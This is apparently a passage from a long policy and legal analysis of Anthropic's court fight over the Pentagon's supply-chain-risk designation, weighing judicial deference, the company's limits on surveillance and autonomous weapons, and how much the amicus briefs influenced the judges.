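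Based on evidence since March, the prediction that the designation would drive suppliers away from defense work looks doubtful for the largest companies and remains untested for the rest. By 1 May, eight technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, had agreed to put their products on the Pentagon's classified networks, which gave it alternatives to Claude. The designation might still have discouraged smaller companies that nobody counted, or made the large ones less willing to object to a risky use, but a list of signed agreements would not show either effect.

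### The case for deferring

The Constitution makes the President commander in chief, and voters can hold a president, but not a federal judge, responsible for a failed operation. Judges also see only what the parties put in front of them. If the Pentagon wrongly excludes a supplier, the supplier loses money, but if a court wrongly keeps the supplier in, software may fail during an operation and people may die.

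Andy McCarthy, a former federal prosecutor, says judges have long deferred to the government on security. He told the Washington Examiner, for *"Who decides?"*, an article about other security disputes under Trump, that courts "give a wide berth to the executive branch" in times of crisis. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a case about the Navy's refusal to give a worker a security clearance, the Supreme Court described a similar reluctance among judges to interfere in military affairs.

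However, the Court qualified its statement in *Egan* with the words "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". In the 2018 law, Congress gave excluded suppliers the right to challenge their exclusion in the D.C. Circuit. Judges who review an exclusion under that law are doing what Congress asked, although that right does not settle how skeptical they should be.

The argument that possible deaths outweigh a supplier's interests also has no natural limit. An official can describe almost any refusal by a supplier as a danger to troops, so if courts always accepted this argument, suppliers would almost never win. A court needs some evidence of how likely the danger is.

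Expertise is a better reason for deference, but it applies only if experts took part in the decision. Before this dispute, McCord (2025) argued in *Deference to the Executive* that judges had deferred partly because career professionals backed executive decisions. She wrote that the administration had weakened that basis by firing experienced intelligence staff or revoking their clearances for political reasons, and that "the time for this level of deference is over", at least under the current administration.

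If judges applied that to everything an administration did, deference would depend on their opinion of the President. They can ask the narrower question of who assessed a particular risk. In Anthropic's case, Michael did. His responsibilities for AI gave his view some weight, but he was hardly a detached expert, since he was also negotiating with the company.

An essay in Lawfare argued that judicial review can also improve security decisions, because officials are more disciplined and better informed when they expect a judge to examine their work. It also noted that Congress already lets courts handle classified evidence in criminal cases. Secrecy is therefore a better reason to close a hearing or seal a file than to deny review.

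### What the D.C. Circuit deferred to in April

The D.C. Circuit first faced this question when Anthropic asked it to suspend the Section 4713 designation. The court declined to interpret the statute at that stage, so the former judges' main argument could not yet help the company. In weighing the harms, the court wrote that "we do not lightly override the Department's judgments on matters involving national security".

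For this, the panel cited *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), in which the Supreme Court upheld restrictions on travelers from several countries, most of them majority-Muslim. The case is an imperfect match because presidents have unusually broad power over which foreigners may enter the country, while Anthropic is an American company that was claiming its own constitutional rights.

The panel relied on the facts of the dispute as well as precedent. Anthropic had ruled out uses that Hegseth had called essential in January. The department relied on the company for regular updates to a model with built-in safeguards, and the two had recently disagreed about which military operations the existing policy allowed. The judges also thought the relationship had broken down. They wrote that Amodei had "publicly" described the department's statements as "just straight up lies", although those words came from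 his leaked memo to staff.

In the same memo, Amodei told employees that the public saw them as "the heroes" and that Claude had reached second place in the app store. He also said publicly that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected. The panel treated these statements as some evidence that the damage to Anthropic was limited, while accepting that the company had documented potentially significant losses.

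The judges then in effect rejected the former judges' reassurance, writing that a stay would make the military prolong its dealings with "an unwanted vendor of critical AI services" during a major conflict. They were partly right. Suspending the designation would not by itself have required the department to renew a contract with Anthropic or buy anything new from it, but other contractors could have continued to supply products containing Claude, so the department would still have received the technology indirectly. The former judges had accurately described Anthropic's exit from its own contracts but had said too little about the effect on other contractors' contracts.

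Anthropic had a good reply about urgency. According to Clearinghouse's summary of the D.C. Circuit case, the company pointed out that the department wanted it to keep providing Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it. That is hard to reconcile with a fear of imminent sabotage, but more consistent with a modest worry, since an organization may distrust a product and still need time to remove it safely.

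The judges deferred to the government in April, but they called Anthropic's challenges "substantial" and put the case on a fast schedule. Their deference was therefore a decision about who should bear the risk while the case continued. Acting attorney general Todd Blanche was less cautious after the order, declaring "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

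### What the majority left to Hegseth

In September the court reached the legal questions, and the former judges received much of the review they had asked for. Katsas and Rao interpreted the statute and considered Anthropic's constitutional claims, and did not hold that national security put the designation beyond the reach of a court. They read the law more broadly than the former judges did.

The appeals court deferred to the executive on the risk, holding that weighing the dangers against each other was a job for the President and the Secretary of War (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Officials could reasonably predict from Claude's past refusals and the dispute over an overseas operation that a future version might refuse something the military wanted. Even the former judges' rule gives the executive the most room on predictions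 of this kind.

The result therefore depended mostly on the majority's definition, under which a supplier can be a risk without deceiving anyone. With that definition, the panel needed to defer only a little to find that Anthropic might be a risk. The former judges' distinction could have changed the result only if the panel had also accepted their reading of the law.

The majority was less convincing when it accepted that milder measures were not reasonably available. The Secretary may be the right person to balance the risks, but Congress required him to consider the alternatives, and a court can check whether he did so without balancing the risks itself. By accepting his preference for a "clean break", the majority came close to treating his authority to choose as proof that he had chosen properly.

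Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a ‘Supply Chain Risk’*, welcomed the ruling, arguing that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. Anthropic had never said otherwise, so this is a better argument for ending the contract than for designating the company a supply chain risk.

Henderson refused to read the statute more broadly because of the Secretary's concern. At the May hearing, she spoke of "spectacular overreach" and saw no evidence of malice, according to Bloomberg Government. Her dissent closely fits the former judges' distinction. A judge can accept everything Hegseth believed about the operational harm from Anthropic's limits and still conclude that Congress did not give him this remedy.

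### Why Lin found the record too thin

Lin started from the same principle as the majority, writing in August that the government is "certainly owed deference on weighty issues of national security". But she wanted an "articulable basis" for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model, and she did not find one in the "slim" record. She had already appeared unconvinced at the July hearing that the designation was based on a credible threat, according to Law360's *Judge Wary Of DOD Excuse For Anthropic Security Risk Label*.

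The judge might have hesitated if the department had given her even a few pages explaining why Anthropic was likelier than other suppliers to tamper with a model, and why testing would miss it. She had evidence to the contrary, including the department's own earlier vetting of Anthropic and its willingness to keep negotiating after the designation.

The government could answer that officials who deal with a company for months may have good reason to distrust it without being able to point to a single incident. Hegseth's contradictory threats may also have been bargaining tactics. Both points are fair, but the first would justify deferring to a personal grudge as readily as to a sincere suspicion. Lin's warning that national security is "not a blank check" to punish critics echoes *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), in which a Supreme Court plurality said much the same about war and citizens' rights.

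The free speech claim also made the thin record more damaging to the government, because the retaliation test required the government to prove that it would have acted anyway. And a general has no more expertise than a judge in determining whether an official acted out of resentment.

In Washington, the record kept growing after Anthropic sued. The judges granted Anthropic's request to combine the original case with its challenge to Hegseth's June refusal to reconsider, and ordered more briefs over Henderson's objection. That gave the department another chance to explain itself. It also made it less damaging to have explained so little in March, which gives officials less incentive to justify their decision before they exclude the next supplier.

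## Were Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons reasonable?

A court can decide how much to trust Hegseth without deciding whether Anthropic's two limits were good, but several amici addressed the limits. Two civil liberties groups defended the surveillance limit, and Catholic theologians defended both limits on moral grounds. A coalition of human rights groups told Judge Lin that the weapons limit was far too weak.

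### What the government already buys

The ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) gave the most detailed defense of either limit. Their March brief to the D.C. Circuit, included in *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), defends the limit on surveillance and does not address autonomous weapons. It begins with the information about Americans that the Pentagon and other agencies already hold or can buy.

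Much of this information comes from phone apps. Data brokers combine location records from apps with browsing histories, credit data and public records, then sell the result. The Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged in a 2021 memorandum that it had been buying location data from phones in the United States for two and a half years. Analysts needed approval from agency officials, but not from a judge, to search the American part of the database. According to the memorandum, officials had approved only five such searches in that time, a figure the ACLU and CDT left out.

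Other parts of the military bought similar products. U.S. Special Operations Command paid for Locate X, which lets a user draw a shape on a map, see the phones inside it, and trace where else one of them has been. The company X-Mode paid developers to put its code in their apps, including a Muslim prayer app and dating apps, and sold the resulting location data to military customers. The National Security Agency and U.S. Cyber Command bought "netflow" records, which can reveal the websites a person visits.

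Some of the groups' other evidence is older or less relevant. Their figures on bulk collection abroad come from leaks published in 2013 and 2014, and several of their examples concern immigration agencies. The data purchases matter more because Pentagon officials have confirmed them and because Anthropic's negotiations reportedly broke down over this kind of data.

### What AI adds to the data

The groups' clearest example is a purchased dataset that shows the movements of thousands of phones, with no names or numbers attached. An analyst could still identify a phone's owner. Suppose one phone is at the same house every night, at a hospital on weekdays and at a mosque on Friday afternoons. If property records name the couple who own the house, and the hospital's website lists one of them as a nurse, the phone is probably hers. The analyst can then add her browsing records and public posts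 to the file, along with the owners of any phones that are often near hers in the evening.

An analyst could do this by hand for one phone, but AI could do it for every phone, removing the friction that Irpan had described. The ACLU and CDT therefore thought AI would change the nature of surveillance as well as make it cheaper.

Products like Claude account for only part of that change. Ordinary database software could match phones to addresses long before large language models existed. Language models can also read material that doesn't fit in a table, such as posts and messages, and combine it with other data. The groups did not show that the Pentagon had used Claude in this way or planned to.

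They also warned about mistakes. Police in the United States have wrongly arrested at least 12 people after face recognition software misidentified them. Officials could make the same kind of error with the phone data, although the technology is different. If the phone in the example belonged to the nurse's husband, everything in her file after the first step would be about the wrong person.

### Why "lawful" rules out so little

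The Pentagon said it wanted Claude only for lawful uses. The ACLU and CDT replied that the law permits much of what they had described:

- The Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires a warrant, court order or subpoena when agencies demand certain data from communications companies. It does not cover purchases from data brokers.
- The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) regulates several kinds of surveillance but does not explicitly cover purchases.
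- A 2016 Pentagon manual treats information that anyone can buy as "publicly available". Staff may deliberately collect such information about Americans if they reasonably believe a department function requires it.

The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needed a warrant to obtain seven days of a phone's location history from its carrier. The Defense Intelligence Agency considered the ruling narrow and said it did not address purchases. On that view, an agency can buy records much like those it would need a warrant to demand. The Supreme Court had not decided whether such purchases require a warrant when the groups filed.

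The groups also showed how officials had stretched the wording of earlier limits. One law let the government obtain business records "relevant" to an investigation, which officials secretly interpreted to include records of nearly every phone call in the country. Bans on "intentional" collection can be stretched in a similar way. An agency can buy a worldwide dataset for its information on foreigners, knowing that it also covers Americans, and then call the collection of Americans' data unintentional. OpenAI's amended Pentagon agreement also relies on the word "intentional."

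This is a good argument for having a surveillance limit, because a contract that allows everything lawful adds no protection where the law has a gap. But it is weaker support for the limit Anthropic chose. The ACLU and CDT noted a press report that Anthropic had not objected to the use of Claude on information collected under FISA. That information may include messages from a program that is aimed at nearly 300,000 foreign targets and also collects the messages of Americans in contact with them. The groups acknowledged that this raised "important questions" about what Anthropic meant by mass surveillance. Anthropic's limit also applied only to Claude, so agencies could keep buying the data and analyze it with other tools.

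### The theologians on killing

The Catholic brief came from fourteen scholars of theology, philosophy and social thought. Four of them, including Charles Camosy of the Catholic University of America and Joseph Vukov of Loyola University Chicago, wrote the main argument. The Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026) wrote their Washington brief as individuals and said they "do not purport to represent or speak for the broader Catholic Church".

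Their argument about weapons comes from just war theory, and in particular from its rules on how to fight once a war has begun. It has five steps:

1. An attack is morally permissible only if its force is proportionate to a legitimate military goal and it respects the immunity of noncombatants.
2. Someone has to judge whether each particular attack meets those conditions.
3. The judgment requires practical wisdom, "not mere pattern matching", so a human being has to make it.
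4. A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without that human judgment.
5. No attack by such a weapon can therefore meet the conditions, even if it hits the right target.

The theologians' conclusion is stricter than Anthropic's position. Anthropic and the OpenAI and Google employees objected that current AI is unreliable. The theologians agreed, and compared it unfavorably with Waymo's self-driving cars, which they said the company expects to be at least ten times safer than human drivers. But they would also oppose a perfectly reliable autonomous weapon, so their argument supports a permanent ban, which Anthropic never requested.

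The fourth step is open to challenge. Suppose a commander orders a weapon to attack any tank in a certain stretch of desert during the next hour. She has judged the military goal and the danger to civilians, but in advance, and for a type of target rather than a particular tank. Little may change in an empty desert before the attack, but in a city a family could walk past the tank a minute later, so the theologians' argument is much more persuasive for cities than for deserts. It is weakest for missile defense, the exception Irpan allowed, where the target is not a person. The theologians did not discuss such cases.

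The Catholic thinkers who supported Anthropic also argued, without relying on Catholic teaching, that autonomous weapons make it harder to say who is responsible for a death and may speed up decisions until nobody has time to intervene. Camosy told Crux that "war is a human activity" (*Prominent Catholic thinkers pen brief for embattled AI giant Anthropic*, 2026).

### The theologians on surveillance

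The Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists based their objection to mass surveillance on human dignity. In Catholic thought, dignity is the basis of individual rights and also protects people's relationships, which private communication exists to serve. They argued that a government that collects those communications for its own ends treats people as objects and their relationships as "mere sources of data". They accepted that privacy is not an absolute right, but thought mass surveillance by the Pentagon "clearly oversteps" what can be justified.

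The scholars also argued from subsidiarity, the principle that the smallest competent body should handle a matter. Mass surveillance gives a distant authority power over people it knows little about, at the expense of local governments and police. This argument is less convincing for national security. If a foreign spy network operates in twenty states, the national government may be the smallest body able to deal with it. The scholars also used the word "clearly" without answering the hardest question, which is how many people an investigation must cover before it becomes mass surveillance.

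In October, the theologians also supported Anthropic's request for a rehearing by the full D.C. Circuit. Payne (2026) reports in *Teólogos católicos pedem limites para uso de inteligência artificial na guerra* that they again asked for "defined normative boundaries" on AI in war and said Anthropic had behaved as a responsible corporate citizen. The passages Payne reported closely match the March brief, so the theologians probably added little about the limits.

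The theologians were right not to claim that they spoke for everyone, as later Catholic debate shows. Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical on AI in May. In July, Albert and Wiley (2026), two Catholics working in national security, discussed it in the podcast episode *Balancing Morality and Lethality in Military AI*. They looked for a way to keep an American advantage in military AI while respecting the sanctity of life. The episode notes describe the pope as having denounced centuries of Church doctrine on just wars. If that description is right, the theologians' main argument relies on a tradition that the pope has since questioned.

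They also said they did not favor Anthropic in general. Catholic University reports that one of its scholars, apparently Camosy, has attended meetings on AI and ethics that Anthropic organized at its headquarters. Judges might have wanted to know this, but it is hard to see the company's influence in a brief whose position would rule out weapons Anthropic might someday accept.

### The uses Anthropic allowed

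The human rights groups supported neither side because they thought the dispute should be about semi-autonomous targeting, in which software recommends a target and a person approves the strike, rather than the fully autonomous weapons covered by Anthropic's limit. The military was already using Claude for semi-autonomous targeting in Iran, through the Maven system. Center for Constitutional Rights' *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court to Take into Account* (2026) announced the groups' first brief, which the Center filed on 13 March with the Abolitionist Law Center, Access Now and Tech Justice Law.

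Their argument is about the kill chain, the soldiers' term for the process of identifying, tracking and attacking a target. The groups said AI had shortened this from days or weeks to seconds. An officer may then have to approve a recommendation drawn from far more data than anyone could read in the time available. Her approval is a formality unless she checks the recommendation thoroughly, which would lose the military much of the speed it wanted from AI. The department's AI strategy, which the groups quoted, prioritizes speed, stating that "speed wins".

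Tech Justice Law Project's *Brief of Amici Curiae Human Rights and Technology Justice Organizations* (2026), updated in June to add a fifth group, SOMO, cites an experiment in which 39 of 40 participants followed faulty automated recommendations even though they could have checked them. This is good evidence that people defer to machines, but a group of 40 cannot show how trained officers behave in combat. The brief also cites press reports that Israeli soldiers spent only seconds reviewing AI-selected targets in Gaza, and sometimes confirmed only that the target was male. Those reports come closest to showing the danger the groups described, but they concern another army using other software.

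The evidence from Iran concerns Claude more directly. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,750 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, and within Maven, Claude reportedly suggested and prioritized hundreds of targets. The strikes reportedly included one on a girls' elementary school that killed 175 people, nearly all children. A preliminary American investigation found that a U.S. missile had hit the school, reportedly because of outdated targeting data. The groups did not show that Claude had selected the school. Human analysts could have used the same outdated data, although a model might also have passed it on without a warning.

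They also cited a study in which leading models, including Claude Sonnet 4, chose nuclear strikes in 95 percent of simulated war games. That result is alarming, but it is weak evidence of whether a model can tell a school from a barracks.

The Tech Justice Law Project and its partners then claimed more than their evidence supported. They argued that the department breaks the law each time it uses Claude to shorten the kill chain to seconds, because officers cannot assess in that time whether a target is military and whether the harm to civilians would be excessive. But they had no direct evidence of how long American officers spent on each target in Iran. An officer can still have an hour to examine a recommendation that a system produced in seconds. Several of the war crimes they listed also require willful conduct, so a mistaken strike alone would not be enough.

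Even so, they identified a serious gap in Anthropic's position. Human approval protects civilians only if the person has enough time and information to say no, and a ban on full autonomy guarantees neither. Maddy Batt of Tech Justice Law pointed out a similar gap in the surveillance limit. She told the Center for Constitutional Rights that the limit allowed mass surveillance of noncitizens in the United States.

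In March, the Tech Justice Law Project and its partners had cited an estimate of over 1,200 civilian deaths in Iran. Their June brief put civilian deaths at more than 1,700, out of over 3,600 total deaths by early April. By June they could also quote Anthropic's own evidence for summary judgment. One company declaration said that Claude Gov could deliver "actionable intelligence within seconds" and that Anthropic had instructed it to assume its government users were "acting under lawful authority". Anthropic presumably offered these details to show that it was a useful and cooperative supplier, but the groups used them to argue that the company might be complicit in war crimes.

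Their objection always extended beyond Anthropic. Michael says the department has moved Maven to other companies' models, so the objection now applies at least as much to those suppliers.

### The Pentagon's answer

In arguing for an "all lawful uses" clause, the department assumes that existing rules already restrict dangerous uses of AI. For weapons, the main rule is Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. Even if Anthropic had signed the clause, an officer would not have been allowed to connect Claude to an armed drone on her own initiative.

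But the directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every attack, so a weapon could pass the review and still break Anthropic's limit. The department can also change the directive, because it is a policy and not a statute. The human rights groups quoted Hegseth's complaint about "stupid" rules of engagement, which gives some reason to doubt that he would keep a restriction he found inconvenient. The reply that existing law is enough is even weaker for surveillance, because the ACLU and CDT had identified purchases that the law did not forbid.

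The department also objected to a private company having any say over lawful operations. Michael called Anthropic's terms "an operational veto", and the America First Policy Institute made a similar argument in its brief. Zeale's *Catholic moral theologians, ethicists support AI company's suit against government* reports that the government described its position more modestly, as exercising its right not to contract with Anthropic.

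This objection has some force because the limits are vague. Suppose a foreign agent has been photographing a submarine base, and analysts want Claude to search the movements of 40,000 phones that passed nearby. One person might call this a targeted investigation and another mass surveillance. The analysts may not have time to ask Anthropic's lawyers, and voters cannot remove Amodei if he gives the wrong answer. A military customer has good reason to want clearer terms or a different supplier.

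"Veto" still exaggerates Anthropic's power, because on classified networks the company had no way to enforce its limits and in practice relied on its customer's promise to follow them.

Anthropic was reasonable to request both limits and the Pentagon was reasonable to refuse them, but the case for the surveillance limit is stronger. That limit would have restricted uses of purchased data that the law seems to allow. The weapons limit added a clearer rule where the department already had a review process, and it would not have prevented the rushed approvals that the human rights groups feared.

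### Did the merits of the limits matter in court?

The courts mostly did not decide whether Anthropic's limits were reasonable. In her March order, as the human rights groups quoted it, Judge Lin set aside the "public policy question" of AI's role in war and recognized the Pentagon's "prerogative to decide what AI product it uses". In September, the D.C. Circuit majority accepted that Anthropic meant well but considered its motives irrelevant.

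Whether Anthropic's limits were reasonable does not settle whether the government acted legally. If a supplier barred the Army from using its software on Sundays, the Army should buy from someone else. But blacklisting the company for complaining to a newspaper would still be retaliation, and the limit would not change the meaning of "manipulate" in the 2018 law. Even a very wise limit would not oblige the Army to sign the contract.

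Whether the limits were reasonable could matter indirectly to the case. The ACLU and CDT described the dangers of surveillance to show that Anthropic had spoken about a matter of great public concern, which helps a free speech claim whether or not the speaker is right. A good case for the limits also made the fear of sabotage less plausible, as did the employees' technical arguments.

The human rights groups wanted Lin to go much further and remind both parties that the laws of war bind them. But neither party had asked her to decide whether any strike was lawful, and she could rule on the designation without deciding that. If officers are approving strikes too quickly, Congress or the department itself will probably have to provide the remedy.

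## Were the briefs as strong as commentators said, and did the judges use them?

Judge Lin named neither the theologians nor the human rights groups in her two main orders. She cited briefs from five other groups of amici in March and from two of those five in August. She used them mostly to show that the government's measures were hurting or frightening people outside Anthropic. She relied on the parties to decide why the government had acted, what the statute allowed and whether Anthropic should have had a hearing first.

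Anthropic had a remarkable range of supporters, as commentators said. But the briefs had only a limited effect in San Francisco, where Anthropic won, and there is no sign that they affected the result in Washington, where it lost.

### What commentators praised

In *Anthropic vs. DoW #5*, a post from 18 March, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz marveled at Anthropic's "crazy list of amicus briefs" and pointed out that the government had "zero amicus briefs in their favor". That was true at the time, but the America First Policy Institute filed its brief five weeks later, as O'Neill announced, and only in Washington.

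Mowshowitz praised the list, not any particular argument, and he did not expect it to settle the matter. He thought the request for emergency relief "could go either way" and passed on Dean Ball's warning that an injunction would be hard to get even with such strong facts and so many supporters.

Neil Chilson, a technology policy specialist whom Mowshowitz quoted, gave the most specific praise. He called the Foundation for American Innovation's brief "narrow, careful, and persuasive" because it concentrated on procedures the department seemed to have skipped. Lin accepted its main point, about less intrusive measures, apparently without having received the brief. Chilson may have been right about the quality of the argument, but the Washington judges did have the brief, and all except Henderson ruled the other way.

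Gizmodo said the employees' brief might matter more than most. Courts receive many amicus briefs in high-profile cases, and the briefs have a reputation for being dull, but one can stand out if "the business rivals of the plaintiff take the plaintiff's side". On 23 March, the day before the injunction hearing, *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic’s Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026) grouped the filers and found that they overwhelmingly supported Anthropic.

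Some commentators had written or signed briefs themselves. Ball had signed the foundation's, and Alan Rozenshtein, whom Mowshowitz also quoted, had filed his own. Neither overstated Anthropic's chances. Rozenshtein thought a judge might refuse an injunction if the government dropped its wider ban, because the company's survival would no longer be at stake. But he also said the government could still cancel individual contracts, so he did not see how an injunction would damage its legitimate security interests.

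Lin gave much the same answer to the government eight days later. She did not cite Rozenshtein's brief, and Anthropic's lawyers could easily have made the point without him. An amicus's influence is often hard to trace because the judge may have found the same argument elsewhere.

Enthusiasm rose after the injunction. On 31 March the blogger Aaron Miller (2026), in *Anthropic is winning against DoD*, quoted a passage about "numerous amici" from Lin's order, which he had found in a post by Mowshowitz, and predicted that the department's position would not improve. It did improve on 8 April, when the D.C. Circuit refused Anthropic a stay.

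### What research says about amicus briefs

Scholars have studied amicus briefs mainly in the Supreme Court. Joseph Kearney and Thomas Merrill examined half a century of its decisions for *The Influence of Amicus Curiae Briefs on the Supreme Court* (2000). They found that a side with one or two amicus briefs may do better than an opponent with none, but that a larger difference in the number of briefs does not seem to help. They also found parties were no more likely to win when the justices cited their amici than when the justices didn't. They thought the results best fitted the idea that judges want useful information the parties have not given them.

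In *The Influence of Amicus Curiae Briefs on U.S. Supreme Court Opinion Content* (2015), Paul Collins, Pamela Corley and Jesse Hamner used plagiarism-detection software to find language that justices had borrowed from briefs, including borrowing that citations don't show. The amount borrowed varied with the quality of a brief's argument and the identity of its filer.

Lower-court judges have sometimes been less patient with these briefs. In *Ryan v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (1997), Richard Posner, then chief judge of the federal appeals court in Chicago, complained that most amicus briefs come from a party's allies and repeat its arguments. He thought a court should accept a brief when, for example, the filer has information or a perspective that the parties' lawyers cannot supply.

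New information can also be a problem. In *The Trouble with Amicus Facts* (2014), the law professor Allison Orr Larsen criticized Supreme Court justices for relying on untested factual claims in amicus briefs. A party can answer a sworn declaration with one of its own or question the witness, but an amicus can put a doubtful claim in a brief late in the case, and the claim may end up in the court's opinion.

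Research on the Supreme Court may not fully apply to a trial judge who has two weeks to decide on an injunction. But it suggests that a sensible test is whether Anthropic's supporters told the judges something new and reliable.

The number of briefs did not decide the cases. In March Anthropic had eleven known briefs in San Francisco against none for the government, and it won the injunction. In Washington it had twelve against none that month and lost its request for a stay. It had fifteen against one there in April and lost the case. These results are a good reason not to treat a long list of amici as a sign that a party will win, though they are too few to confirm Kearney and Merrill's findings.

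### Were the rivals really writing against their own interest?

People are more willing to believe a statement that could harm the speaker's interests. The OpenAI signatories supported Anthropic, a competitor, even though excluding Anthropic might bring their employer more business. Gizmodo was right that a judge could find this striking.

But the signatories also had a reason to side with Anthropic. Mowshowitz argued that by the government's reasoning, OpenAI should count as a supply chain risk too, and so should Google once it began supplying the military with AI. An engineer at either company could dislike Anthropic and still not want the Pentagon to have this power. Signing the brief was therefore less of a sacrifice than it looked. The same interest makes their account of fear in the industry more believable, since they were describing a threat to companies like their own.

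The word "rivals" also obscures whether employees, companies or trade associations were speaking. Irpan contrasted the employees' personal signatures with Microsoft's brief, which he described as "speaking for the company". Mowshowitz's report on the trade associations' brief listed the companies they represent, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. A reader could easily mistake that for a list of companies backing Anthropic.

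Financial interests are an obvious reason to doubt the industry briefs. Microsoft had invested in Anthropic, Google owned part of it, and contractors faced the cost of replacing Claude. Figures and sworn evidence therefore mattered more, but the briefs mostly lacked both.

Publicity was clearly part of the purpose too. TechNet, the America First Policy Institute, the Center for Constitutional Rights, the Foundation for American Innovation and the former judges' law firm all announced their briefs online, usually within days of filing. TechNet said its coalition represented "a significant portion of the U.S. economy". Such announcements reach members, donors and clients as well as reporters. A brief can serve those audiences and still be useful to a judge, but public attention is weak evidence of its value in court.

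### How much did political range, expertise and speed add?

The supporters did come from across the political spectrum. The ACLU, the libertarian Cato Institute, conservative lawyers, and former judges appointed by both parties all thought the government had gone too far, which made the objection harder to dismiss as partisan.

However, the America First Policy Institute, which is close to the administration, took the government's side. Ball, a conservative who supported Anthropic, complained in March about the "New Tech Right" and its "willingness to throw Anthropic under the bus", so he evidently felt that many conservatives in the industry had sided against the company. The Center for Constitutional Rights and its partners supported neither party and attacked one of Anthropic's limits as inadequate.

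Expertise helped most when the judge did not already have it. Gibson Dunn promoted the former judges' brief as drawing on their "centuries of collective experience", but the judges who received it were themselves experienced in reviewing government decisions. In a March order, for example, Lin quoted *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* for the principle that national security does not justify "abdication of the judicial role", and she repeated the passage almost word for word in an August order. The former judges' first known filing in her court came in June, after she had already made their central point.

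By contrast, a federal judge is unlikely to know how a two-person software company checks its code for Claude's work, or what a cloud company's lawyers are asking. ACT and the trade associations could tell Lin, and she cited both.

The deadline that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set for Anthropic's amici passed before even Anthropic had seen the Michael memorandum, so the amici could not have answered it in any of their eleven supporting briefs. Filing so quickly showed how alarmed people were, but it left the amici with little to say about the government's actual reasons.

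### "Attempted corporate murder" and the March order

At the hearing on 24 March, Lin said she was troubled that the measures did not seem "tailored to the stated national security concern". She then mentioned that one of the amicus briefs used the term "attempted corporate murder" (Fortune, 2026).

Two days later she used the phrase on the second page of her order for the Northern District of California, without identifying the brief it came from. She wrote that the measures "might not be murder" but "would cripple Anthropic". She based that conclusion on the company's sworn evidence, including its chief financial officer's forecast of lost revenue.

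The sentence that Mowshowitz and Miller circulated is on the next page, where Lin wrote that "numerous amici have also described wide-ranging harm to the public interest". She had already stated that the measures were probably unlawful and that Anthropic was suffering irreparable harm, so the harm the amici described was an additional reason for the injunction.

The table shows where she cited each amicus in the two orders.

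| Amicus | March order | August order |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Google employees | Effects on others; chilled speech; public interest | Effects on others; chilled speech |
| Technology trade associations | Effects on others | Effects on others; chilled speech |
| ACT | How customers use Claude; effects on others; public interest | – |
| "Values-led investors" | Chilled speech | – |
| "Military leaders" | Public interest | – |
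| Unidentified brief | The phrase "attempted corporate murder" | – |

Some of these citations hardly mattered. Lin cited ACT's brief for the fact that engineers use Claude to write, test and fix code. Nobody would dispute this, and a sworn declaration supported the same passage.

She then described confusion among outsiders, citing ACT on Claude Code and open-source software, and the trade associations on existing products and cloud hosting. Anthropic was less able to explain these examples itself, because they concerned other companies' products and customers.

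In the part on retaliation, Lin cited the employees' and investors' briefs to show that the measures would discourage an ordinary person from speaking. The investors had made the unusual argument that they choose companies partly for the companies' principles, and so lose information they need if companies become afraid to state them. But the government did not dispute that the measures would discourage speech, so Lin did not need either brief to decide the point.

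She gave the amici noticeable weight on only one contested question, the public interest. She wrote that they had "credibly described significant harms to the public interest". She cited, for example, military leaders' warning that the measures would "materially detract from military readiness and operational safety", the employees' fears about the effect on professional debate, and the costs to ACT's small developers.

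The warning about readiness fits Larsen's criticism fairly well. It was an unsworn prediction on a subject the two sides saw very differently, and Lin seems to have believed it partly because of who made it. A former service secretary knows a lot about military readiness, but the Washington judges thought readiness supported the opposite conclusion, and no witness had testified about it for the amici.

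The government could have answered the amici, because its brief was due four days after their deadline. According to Lin, the only two public harms it raised were that a hostile supplier might sabotage a military system and that an injunction would stop officials from carrying out a statute. Neither responds to the amici's points about contractors or open debate.

Even so, Lin could have reached the same result without the amici. She had already written that a probable constitutional violation tips this part of the test "decisively" toward the person whose rights are at stake. She also noted that her injunction did not require the government to use Claude, which resolved the sabotage concern.

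### A possible effect at the hearing

A brief can also help by giving a judge questions to ask. ACT told Lin on 13 March that developers were unsure about Claude Code. Eleven days later, the government's lawyer agreed in court that the Section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude Code, under a general license, to write software for a national security system. He also agreed that the department did not intend to drop contractors for doing unrelated business with Anthropic, which largely answered the trade associations' question about hosting Claude for commercial customers.

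Those concessions had some value for the companies that ACT and the associations represent. They also helped Anthropic by showing how far Hegseth's public statement went beyond what the government would defend. Lin might have asked the same questions without the briefs, since Anthropic had itself raised the ban's effect on contractors. Still, if the briefs changed anything in the San Francisco case, they seem more likely to have influenced her questions than the legal parts of her order.

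The answers were incomplete. The government refused to accept an order against Hegseth's ban, saying it was still assessing the situation. The concession about Claude Code did not cover the broader Section 4713 designation.

### The briefs Lin did not cite in March

Lin cited nothing from Microsoft's brief, at least by name, although Microsoft was the largest company to file. The most likely reason is procedural. Microsoft had asked for a temporary restraining order, but on 10 March, the day it filed, Lin decided to treat Anthropic's request as one for a preliminary injunction so that both sides could develop a fuller record, so she never had to decide whether to grant the short pause Microsoft wanted. Microsoft's practical points about rebuilding products also overlapped with those of the trade associations, whose brief was more useful to her because it described what their members did not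 know.

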